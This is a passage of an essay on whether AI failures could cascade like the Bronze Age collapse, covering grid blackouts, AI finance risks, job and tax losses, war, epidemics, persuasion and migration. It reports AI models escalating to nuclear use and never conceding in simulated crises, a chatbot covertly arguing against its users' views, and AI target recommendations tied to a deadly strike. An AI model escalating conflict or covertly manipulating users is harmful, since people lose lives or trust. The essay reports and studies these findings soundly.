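| Switzerland's compulsory stocks of basic foods | 3 to 4 months |

The hospital figure is a planning requirement, and hospitals need not hold that much fuel. Few countries require food stocks as large as Switzerland's.

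The largest reserves are in central depots, while homes, hospitals and substations have enough for only a few days. A government that could move supplies with its own lorries, portable pumps and paper records could keep people fed for much longer than shops could. The hardest period would begin when local supplies ran out, after about three or four days, and last until emergency deliveries reached most people.

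Spain restored its grid in 16 hours, within the 24 hours for which control rooms and substations should have backup power. If a restart takes several days, crews must also keep recharging or refuelling the equipment they are using for it. Britain's new standard, which takes effect at the end of 2026, requires its system operator to be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. If Britain meets that standard, a total blackout should end before the worst food shortages begin.

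### What would make an outage last for months

The record favours the sceptics, because all of these systems recovered within weeks. Operators ended the air traffic stoppage in hours and the Iberian blackout in less than a day. CrowdStrike's customers needed up to about ten days to recover, and the American food wholesaler about three weeks. In each case, most of the surrounding economy still worked, so engineers had phones, fuel, spare parts and somewhere to buy food. These cases show how quickly a functioning country can repair one failed system, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly it could repair several at once.

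Physical damage could extend a power outage from days to months. Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines, are especially slow to replace. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported in 2024 that buyers were waiting between 80 and 210 weeks for them. Software can sometimes cause such damage. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a large generator with commands sent by computer. Damaging many machines this way would be much harder than crashing the computers that monitor them, because grids have protective devices and companies use different designs.

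An attacker could also keep undoing the repairs. Suppose an attack disables N sites, crews repair r sites a day and the attacker disables another a sites a day. The time needed to restore them all is

T = N / (r − a)

If an attack has disabled 100 sites and crews repair 20 a day, the work takes five days. If the attacker disables another 15 a day, it takes 20 days. At 19 a day it takes 100 days, and at 20 the crews never catch up. These figures are invented, but small changes in the speed of attack or repair can matter this much when the two are nearly equal. AI could speed up both. Crews can stop the attacker from disabling more sites by disconnecting the equipment from outside networks and running it by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did, if enough people still know how.

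Old software can slow recovery from an attack. Criminals shut down most of the British Library's online services in October 2023. The library was still restoring some of them more than a year later, partly because its older programs could not run on new, secure equipment. The same delay would be much more serious in a system that pays pensions or schedules fuel deliveries.

The size of the affected area may matter most. France helped Spain restart its grid, and the mainland United States sent Puerto Rico food, fuel and repair crews. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that nearly 3,000 more people than usual died in Puerto Rico in the six months after Hurricane Maria, but the island kept its government, and most people stayed. An AI-related outage would be more dangerous if it also disabled neighbouring countries, because they would all need the same engineers, transformers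 and fuel at once.

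## AI's effects on finance, jobs and state revenue

A Bronze Age palace that lost its trade also lost revenue that paid its officials and soldiers. A modern government can borrow to cover lost revenue, but only while lenders expect its taxes to keep coming in.

AI could reduce those taxes by disappointing investors or by replacing workers. If it earns less than investors hope, share prices could fall and leave lenders with bad debts. If companies need far fewer employees, wages will fall, and so will the taxes on them. Both could happen together, because AI might replace workers while competition from cheap models leaves AI companies with little profit. AI systems that manage money could cause trouble much faster if they all sold the same shares or withdrew money from the same bank at once.

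### How a fall in AI investment could spread

A stock market crash does the most harm when people have borrowed to invest. The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but the recession was mild. The fall in house prices before the 2008 crisis did far more damage because households and banks had borrowed so much against houses.

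AI companies are borrowing more. In October 2025 the Bank of England's *All chips in!* found that American shares were almost as expensive relative to past earnings as at the peak in 2000, and expected debt to pay for a significant part of the new data centres. According to MLex's *More debt financing for AI infrastructure could test financial stability, BOE warns* (2025), the Bank's view at the time was that a fall in AI share prices would not necessarily harm the financial system severely, but that debt could make the harm worse.

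A year later, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that the largest data-centre owners would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The data-centre owners' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion, and many of the commitments are not on their balance sheets.

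Some of the money invested in AI also returns to the investor as sales. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which promises to spend $10 billion on the chip maker's products. The chip maker can expect higher sales, the developer looks more valuable, and lenders may take both as signs of demand. If the developer fails to find enough customers, it cancels the order, and the chip maker loses a sale as well as much of its investment. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

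A crash could spread from these companies to the rest of the economy in five steps:

1. AI companies report poor earnings, and their share prices fall.
2. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money have to repay some of it, so they sell other things they own, including government bonds.
3. Data-centre owners struggle to repay their loans. Pension funds, insurers and private lending funds lose money.
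4. Banks that lent to those funds protect themselves by lending less to ordinary businesses.
5. Businesses cut investment and jobs, and the government collects less tax.

Markets recently went through the start of this sequence. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week in November 2026. Hedge funds, which often invest with borrowed money, made the fall worse by reducing their debts, but other markets suffered little and prices partly recovered. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concludes that the British financial system has been resilient, but warns that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress more likely to spread.

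Banks are better prepared than in 2008. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) describes euro area banks as well placed to absorb losses, and thinks an AI crash would reach them mainly through their links with funds and other non-bank lenders. The global picture is more mixed. In an IMF simulation of a severe downturn, banks holding 22 per cent of the world's bank assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, compared with 18 per cent a year earlier. Such a bank would not necessarily have failed, but it would have to raise money or lend less.

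If the data-centre building boom ended, the direct loss to the United States would be fairly small. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3 per cent, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of higher share prices brings the gain to about 0.6 per cent. American output fell by about 4 per cent in the recession that began in 2007, so a fall in AI investment could cause a loss on that scale only if debts spread the damage. Countries that export chips and other data-centre equipment would suffer larger direct losses.

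The greater worry is that a crash would coincide with other trouble. Members of the Financial Stability Board (2026), which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries, worried in June that several shocks could set off several weaknesses at once. In August its chair repeated the warning about AI share prices and raised concerns about government debt and private lending, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026). The war with Iran has already raised energy prices and interest rates. Higher rates make government debt more expensive and reduce what investors will pay for AI shares, so a further rise could cause a synchronous failure by starting a crash and leaving governments with less money to deal with it.

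### AI systems that sell or withdraw money together

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 showed how trading programs can drive one another. American regulators found that one firm had used a program to sell 75,000 share-index contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling speed according to trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Share indexes, already down, fell another 5 or 6 per cent in minutes. The Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

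Afterwards, regulators introduced pauses for individual shares, and later price bands outside which a share cannot trade. They also tightened the rules for stopping the whole American stock market. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 now halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halt was triggered four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, and trading resumed each time.

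Trading pauses can cause problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, there were nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds, and investors struggled to value funds while some of the shares in them were not trading. Pauses also give people time to think, but that time may help less if AI systems resume trading with the same strategy.

Whether AI investors would all sell together depends partly on how they make decisions. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated AI agents that had each invested in the same fund. Each agent could stay or withdraw. A very weak fund would fail whatever the agents did, and a very strong one would survive even if they all withdrew. Between those extremes, the fund's survival depended on how many stayed.

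Some agents used Q-learning, a method that learns from trial and error. All of them withdrew, even from strong funds. A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Suppose staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing the other time, while leaving always pays 1. Staying is worth 1.8 on average. After each result, the agent updates its estimate of what staying is worth:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

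where α is how strongly the agent reacts to its latest experience. If α is 0.5, a single failure cuts the estimate from 1.8 to 0.9. Leaving now looks better, and an agent that leaves every time never discovers that staying would usually have paid more.

Other agents used large language models, which reasoned from a written description of the fund. None of them left a strong fund. In the uncertain middle range, though, identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations about what the others would do, and some left while others stayed. When the researchers gave each model slightly different private information about the fund, their expectations became more alike and they acted together. The Q-learning agents ignored such information.

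The experiment suggests that regulators need to know how many investors use AI and which kind they use. It is weaker evidence of how likely a real crash is, because the agents had no human supervisors and no limits on their losses. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Computer Weekly quotes her warning that agents which respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". The Bank is simulating this herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A report carried by Euronext describes one safeguard under consideration, a switch that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

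Bank deposits have no such switch. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, and they asked for another $100 billion the next morning. Most of the deposits exceeded the $250,000 limit on American deposit insurance, so customers had good reason to hurry. Those customers used phones and social media. An article in Fintech Takes describes a hypothetical run in which large depositors have told AI agents to minimise their risk of loss. The agents read the same bad news, many of them run on the same few models, and each decides to move its client's money without needing to copy the others.

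A run like that would begin with a common cause, the shared news and models. It would become a cascade once the withdrawals weakened the bank and led other depositors to leave, or frightened the customers of a second bank. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated the events of March 2023 with language models playing the depositors. In the simulation, the panic spread to First Republic, another Californian bank, which lost 40 per cent of its deposits and failed. A better-capitalised regional bank lost 6 per cent and survived. First Republic really did fail, but the regional bank's survival is weaker evidence because the model assumes that fear spreads less easily to strong banks. The language models also stood in for human customers, so the simulation does not test what AI agents would do with real deposits.

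Banks and brokers can limit what agents do. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the broker Robinhood keeps the money an agent can use in a separate account, with spending limits and a way to shut the agent off. Limiting withdrawals for all customers is riskier, because customers who expect a limit have a reason to withdraw their money before it takes effect. American regulators removed a rule of this kind from money market funds in 2023 after investors had rushed to withdraw early.

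### From lost jobs to lost taxes

Job losses would cause damage more slowly. People who lose well-paid work spend less, and the shops and restaurants they used then cut staff too. Some people who lose their jobs can't repay their mortgages, so banks lose money and lend less. The government collects less income tax and sales tax just as more people need benefits.

European Commission figures show that taxes on labour, including social security contributions, raise about half of all tax revenue in the European Union. A hypothetical country with the same share might collect 100 units of tax, 50 of them from wages totalling 125, an average tax rate of 40 per cent. If total wages fall by 10 per cent, or 12.5 units, the government loses 5 units in tax. If that 12.5 becomes company profit, which this country taxes at 20 per cent, the government recovers 2.5 units, leaving a net loss of 2.5.

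| Where companies pay tax on the extra profit | Tax recovered | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| All at home | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Half at home, half abroad | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| All abroad | 0 | 5 |

Even if all the profit stays in the country, the tax on it replaces only half of the lost revenue. Domestic taxable profits would have to rise by 25, twice what workers lost, to fill the gap. That could happen if AI made the economy grow quickly. Otherwise the government would have to raise the tax on the extra profit to 40 per cent or find the money elsewhere. The real gap would probably be larger, because the example leaves out benefit payments and the fall in sales taxes.

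Countries that buy AI from abroad could do worst. Well over a million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other office jobs for foreign companies. If those companies replaced them with an American AI service, the Philippines would lose their wages and the United States could tax much of the profit. The global minimum tax of 15 per cent, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, would help the Philippines little, because the country where a company reports its profit has the first claim to the extra tax.

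The effect on state revenue also depends on who loses work. In the United States, the top tenth of taxpayers by income pays about 70 per cent of federal income tax. Replacing 1,000 lawyers and programmers would therefore cost the government far more in lost tax than replacing 1,000 shop assistants, although the shop assistants might need help sooner.

American figures show little sign of this so far. According to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, which is low by past standards, although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also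 estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above their earlier trend.

These numbers could overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people whom companies never hired because AI was doing the work. The construction jobs will not last if the building stops, and few graphic designers who lose their jobs will take them. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. But a 10 per cent fall in the country's total wages would be a much larger change, and nothing in the November figures suggests that one has begun.

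### What governments can do that palaces could not

Modern governments have survived much larger losses of revenue than the 5 per cent in the example. American federal revenue fell by about a sixth between 2008 and 2009, but the government borrowed, kept paying its soldiers and officials, and increased spending to support the economy.

In a modern banking panic, a central bank can lend as much of its own currency as the banks need. After the run on Silicon Valley Bank, the American authorities guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, and offered other banks emergency loans. A few more banks failed, but most depositors kept their money where it was. An ancient palace could not respond this way, because it paid people in grain and other goods, which it could not create on demand. Its closest equivalent to a central bank was a neighbouring king who might send a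 shipment.

Job losses caused by AI would also differ from the loss of a harvest, because the country would still have at least as many goods and services as before. When a palace's grain stopped coming, people had less to eat, but if an AI system takes over the work of an insurance office, customers can still buy insurance. The government would have to tax whoever now receives the income and support the people who have lost theirs, which is politically hard but much easier to survive than a famine.

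Local governments have less protection. Most American states must balance their budgets, and state and local governments cut more than half a million jobs after 2008. In Detroit, as car factories closed and residents left, the city collected less tax and its services got worse, which gave more people a reason to leave. By the time it went bankrupt in 2013, about 40 per cent of its street lights were not working. Supporters of the cascade view propose a similar loop for Bronze Age palaces, but Detroit had state and federal governments above it that still worked. Michigan appointed a manager to run the city, and a federal court cancelled about $7 billion of its debts.

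National governments are less able to respond to a crisis than they were in 2008. American federal debt has since grown from about 40 to about 100 per cent of yearly output. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high debt, inflation and borrowing costs leave policymakers much less able to support their economies after a shock. Central banks have been raising interest rates to control inflation, and a large rescue could make inflation worse. Borrowing also suits a recession, when revenue will probably return within a few years, better than it suits a lasting shift of income from wages to profits. A government facing that shift would eventually need new taxes, and the companies earning the profits could lobby against them or move elsewhere.

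Deposit insurance also has limits. It protects people's deposits, but it can't help them buy food on a day when a cyberattack has stopped payments. It does not cover investment funds, which now provide much of the lending to AI companies. It also does not address many banks' reliance on the same few AI suppliers. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that this reliance can expose banks to the same fault even when they use AI for different tasks. The FSB's *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies* announces 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, but the board cannot compel any country to enforce them.

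Poor governments that borrow in foreign currencies are the most like the palaces. Their central banks cannot create dollars, and Vamvakidis and Wu find that recent shocks have used up some of developing countries' reserves. If such a country lost export jobs to AI in the same year a financial crash stopped foreign lending, its government might have to choose between paying officials, importing fuel and repaying debts. It could ask the IMF for a loan, but the loan would cover less of its needs if many other countries were asking at the same time.

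## AI's part in war, epidemics, distrust and migration

A government that cannot pay its soldiers is easier to invade or overthrow. Archaeologists who think collapse spread from state to state around 1200 BCE link lost food and revenue to war, revolt and migration, and some also suspect disease. All of these can cross borders and outlast the drought or crash that set them off. If AI can start or worsen them, the effects of a brief AI failure could last much longer than the failure.

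### Faster targeting in the Iran war

President Trump ordered the attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, so AI did not start the war, but it changed how American forces fought it. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from hundreds of sources and recommends targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude. Akram-Boshar's *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the government said in a court case that it had also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI did in seconds work that once took hours or days.

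A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, need not prevent careful checks. If each check took one person half an hour, a thousand would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift each. Planners can also check many targets before a war begins. The danger is that commanders will use the time AI saves to strike more targets, with no more checking than before. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, said that operators had very little time to review each target and that mistakes would follow.

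On the first day, two American missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that several preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI, had led to the strike.

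AI's exact role is still disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. All three claims could be true, because software can recommend a site from outdated data and a person can approve the strike without checking.

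A UN fact-finding mission rejected the explanation that the missiles were meant for a military site next door. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone 2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. This finding concerns legal responsibility and does not establish how much the software contributed.

Research on how soldiers use AI is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less prone than the general public to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. But it also warns that the way senior commanders adopt AI can create risks, however careful individual operators are.

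In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after American forces introduced Maven there. Harm could have risen for other reasons, such as a change in the number or type of strikes, so the finding is better evidence that AI has not made strikes safer than that it has made them more dangerous.

### AI systems in simulated nuclear crises

Decisions about nuclear weapons may leave the least time for doubt. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it. AI might help an officer recognise such an error, or it might speed up the response so much that nobody has time to question the warning.

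Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still influence those decisions by summarising intelligence or suggesting options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three AI models behaved as leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

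| Model | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Most of this use involved tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini chose it deliberately once. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing.

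GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. The deadlines came with particular stories, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. The games also had winners and losers but no real victims, which may have encouraged risks that a model would not recommend to a real government.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice instead of running a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the country and the wording and put each question to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and almost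 all of these were threats. The model that recommended nuclear use most often did so in 1.9 per cent of answers.

A crisis involves many decisions, so a rate of 1.9 per cent is less safe than it sounds next to Payne's results. If each decision independently carried a 1.9 per cent chance of a recommendation to use nuclear weapons, the chance of at least one such recommendation in 15 decisions would be 1 − 0.981¹⁵, or about 25 per cent. A government could reject the advice.

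The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, so an official who asked once could mistake a chance answer for a considered judgement. Companies have since replaced many of the models in both studies, and neither study is a basis for predicting what newer ones would do. Still, the findings are a reason for a government to ask an AI adviser the same question several times, and not to assume that it will suggest a way to back down.

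### Whether AI makes a deliberate epidemic easier

AI could help someone create a dangerous pathogen by explaining difficult laboratory work or helping to design it. In a 2025 test of practical virology, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training to make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 noted that several companies had taken similar precautions.

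Answering questions about biology is easier than doing laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of standard biology tasks, some with AI and the rest with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the main series, so AI gave no measurable advantage overall, though the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and today's models are much stronger than those it tested.

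Design tools have also improved quickly. In March 2025 the US National Academies concluded that no AI tool could yet design a new virus. Six months later, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete, working viruses that infect only bacteria. Designing a virus that spreads between people would be much harder. The evidence suggests that AI is lowering some barriers for people who already have training and equipment, but it is unclear how much it helps beginners.

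Epidemics can also start outside a laboratory, when water and sewage systems fail. War in Yemen wrecked these systems, and by the end of 2017 health workers had counted about a million suspected cases of cholera. A long blackout could do similar harm.

### How much the Justinianic plague weakened states

Disease may also have followed war in the Bronze Age. In the fourteenth century BCE, an epidemic killed many people in the Hittite lands over about twenty years, and King Mursili II blamed it on prisoners captured from Egyptian territory. His kingdom survived for more than a century afterwards. Archaeologists have found no mass graves or texts that would show a great epidemic around 1200 BCE.

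The Justinianic plague is a better-documented test of whether disease can bring down a state. It reached Egypt in 541 CE and Constantinople the next year, and returned repeatedly for about two centuries. Some historians think it killed up to half the people in the Mediterranean world and fatally weakened the eastern Roman Empire.

In *The Justinianic Plague* (2019), Lee Mordechai, Merle Eisenberg and colleagues questioned this. They looked for sudden changes in the number of dated papyri, inscriptions and coins, and in the pollen of farmed plants, and found none that pointed to a disaster on that scale. The historian Peter Sarris replied that such measures can miss a crisis that contemporary laws reveal. In 544 the emperor Justinian tried to stop workers from demanding two or three times their former wages, as they might if many others had died. His government also issued lighter gold coins,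 a sign that it was short of money.

The laws and coins are good evidence of a serious shock, but they also show that the government could still respond. Justinian's armies completed the conquest of Italy in 554. The empire's great territorial losses came about 80 years later, after a long war with Persia. The plague may have left the empire with fewer taxpayers and soldiers, but so much else happened in between that nobody can say how much it contributed to those losses.

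Even enormous loss of life does not necessarily cause a collapse. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351, but the kingdoms of England and France survived and resumed their war.

### What persuasion experiments show about distrust

Archaeologists have proposed that revolts occurred at sites from Hazor to Mycenae. AI could encourage revolt by turning people against their government or one another. Two experiments published in 2026 measured how well AI persuades people, with very different results.

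Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI moved opinions about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points more than the neutral chat, even though they had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes.

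AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity, a conversation with AI also raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the change in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

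Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support by 1 percentage point, which could be chance. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change the user's mind moved support by 21 points.

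The covert method failed partly because suitable moments were rare. The chatbot raised the policy in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned. The rest usually saw a brief remark instead of a sustained argument. People in this group were also more likely than other users to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

Neither experiment measured whether people trusted their government, obeyed the law or joined a riot. Changing someone's view of a policy is very different from persuading them to attack a police station. But a small average effect does not rule out disorder, because a riot needs only a tiny share of the population, such as 1,000 people in a city of a million.

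England had such riots in the summer of 2024. After a 17-year-old boy murdered three girls in Southport, a false rumour spread online that he was an asylum seeker. Crowds attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers, and disorder spread to more than 20 towns and cities. It lasted about a week and ended after the police made hundreds of arrests. A simple lie set off the riots without any skilled persuasion, and the outcome depended on working police and courts. The same rumour would be harder to contain during a blackout, when officials could not easily correct it or move police where they were needed.

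### The Sea Peoples as refugees, raiders or both

"Sea Peoples" is a modern name for several groups that Egyptian texts describe separately, and they may never have acted as one people. Some were certainly fighters. Carvings at Ramesses III's temple at Medinet Habu show a sea battle, but also ox-carts carrying women and children on land. Many scholars think the carts show families migrating, but the historian Robert Drews has argued against that reading, and the king ordered the carvings to celebrate his own victory.

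DNA gives independent evidence that some newcomers settled. In *Ancient DNA sheds light on the genetic origins of early Iron Age Philistines* (2019), Michal Feldman and colleagues studied ten ancient people from Ashkelon, on the coast of Canaan. Infants buried there soon after the Bronze Age had some ancestry from southern Europe that earlier residents lacked. Within about two centuries this ancestry was no longer detectable, probably because the newcomers had married local people. Ashkelon shows no sign of destruction from when the Egyptians left, so the newcomers may have settled fairly peacefully.

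Ten people from one town cannot show how many migrants there were or why they left home. A group could also change roles. The Sherden, for example, raided Egypt and served in its army. Some of the Sea Peoples may well have been refugees who turned to raiding, but the cascade view requires that the fall of one state drove them to attack the next, and the evidence does not show this.

### When displaced people spread instability

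Modern researchers also disagree about whether refugees spread war. *Refugees and the Spread of Civil War* (2006), by Idean Salehyan and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, found that countries receiving refugees from neighbours were more likely to have civil wars, although it stressed that most refugees never take part in violence. *Reexamining the Effect of Refugees on Civil Conflict* (2021), by Yang-Yang Zhou and Andrew Shaver, compared areas within countries and found no evidence that those hosting refugees became more violent.

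The local comparison is the better test of how refugees themselves affect conflict. A war in a neighboring country sends weapons and fighters across the border as well as refugees, so it can cause both the refugees' arrival and the new conflict. But a local study could miss fighting that refugees provoke elsewhere in the country.

The worst cases usually involve armed groups. In 1994 more than a million people fled Rwanda for Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Soldiers and militias responsible for the Rwandan genocide took control of the refugee camps and launched attacks from them. In 1996 Rwanda invaded, and the war brought down Zaire's government the next year.

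By contrast, Colombia took in about 2.8 million Venezuelans and in 2021 began offering them ten-year permits to live and work there. Public services came under strain and some residents were hostile, but no civil war followed. The European Union also gave work rights to more than four million people who fled Ukraine. Host countries seem to absorb newcomers best when they can keep weapons out of camps and let people earn a living.

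AI could displace people indirectly, by destroying jobs, cutting off water and power, or making a war more destructive. Most would probably move within their own country, as about 60 per cent of the world's displaced people do now. Moving would often relieve the crisis, because people would reach places with food and work. Migration would be more dangerous if the same failure had left the region receiving them without power or a working government.

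### What could continue after the first failure ended

Some harms can reproduce themselves. Suppose each infection causes an average of r others. If r is 0.5, the total number of cases, including the first, averages two, and if r is 0.9, it averages ten. Once r reaches 1, the outbreak can continue without a new outside cause. Reprisals in a war can work the same way, although nobody can measure r for them as doctors can for a disease.

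War is the most likely of these harms to keep a crisis going, because each attack gives the other side a new reason to fight, and that reason remains after the original fault is repaired. If a government mistook a software failure for an enemy attack and struck back, engineers might restore the software in a day while the war went on for years. AI did not end the Iran war quickly. American commanders had reportedly hit most of the targets on their list by July, but O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November.

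An epidemic can also outlast its cause, but it slows as people become immune, and vaccines can stop it sooner. Migration is less likely to sustain a crisis unless armed groups control the migrants or their hosts cannot support them. Distrust alone seems the least likely to sustain one, since the effects of persuasion faded within months, but it can make the other harms much harder to end.

The Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 shows how violence and distrust can hinder the response to an epidemic. Doctors had an effective vaccine, but armed groups attacked health workers and treatment centres. In a survey of two affected cities, about a quarter of people said the disease was not real, and those who distrusted the authorities were less willing to be vaccinated. The outbreak lasted almost two years and killed more than 2,200 people.

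## How fast past societies recovered

The time a society took to recover depends on what one measures. Population, trade, writing, cities and governments came back at different speeds, and some never did. Greece, for example, went without writing for about four centuries after its palaces burned, although people there kept farming, making pots and worshipping some of the same gods.

### What returned after the Bronze Age

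Cline studied eight societies of the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East and found that each fared differently after about 1200 BCE. Assyria and Babylonia, in what is now Iraq, came through the crisis with their societies intact. The people of Cyprus and the Phoenicians, who lived in ports in modern Lebanon, changed how they lived and did well. The Hittites and Mycenaeans came close to complete collapse. *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, a Science News review of Cline's book, adds that Egypt lost power and trade, and that ordinary Egyptians probably became poorer.

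| Society | What survived or returned | What it lost | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assyria | Kings, army and scribes; an empire by the ninth century BCE | Land, during almost two centuries of decline | A government that kept working |
| Phoenician ports | Sea trade, which grew as far as Spain | Some trade at first | Ships, and the fall of rival ports such as Ugarit |
| Cyprus | Towns in new places | Old harbours, which filled with silt | Metalworkers who pioneered iron |
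| Egypt | Kingship, temples and writing | Unity and foreign power | An army that drove off the invaders |
| Hittites | Small states in Syria and south-east Turkey | The empire and its capital | A branch of the royal family at Carchemish |
| Greece | Village life and crafts; writing after about 400 years | The palaces, permanently | Local customs and contact with eastern traders |

Assyria outlasted most of its neighbours, then declined and lost much of its land because of drought, famine and attacks by the Arameans, a people from Syria. It recovered by conquering other states. In 717 BCE it took Carchemish, one of the small states that had survived the collapse and carried on Hittite traditions, and ended its independence.

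The Phoenicians also gained from other people's losses. They took over sea routes once dominated by ports that raiders had sacked, and traded purple dye for silver and other metals from Sicily, Sardinia and Spain. Their share of trade grew, although there was less trade overall.

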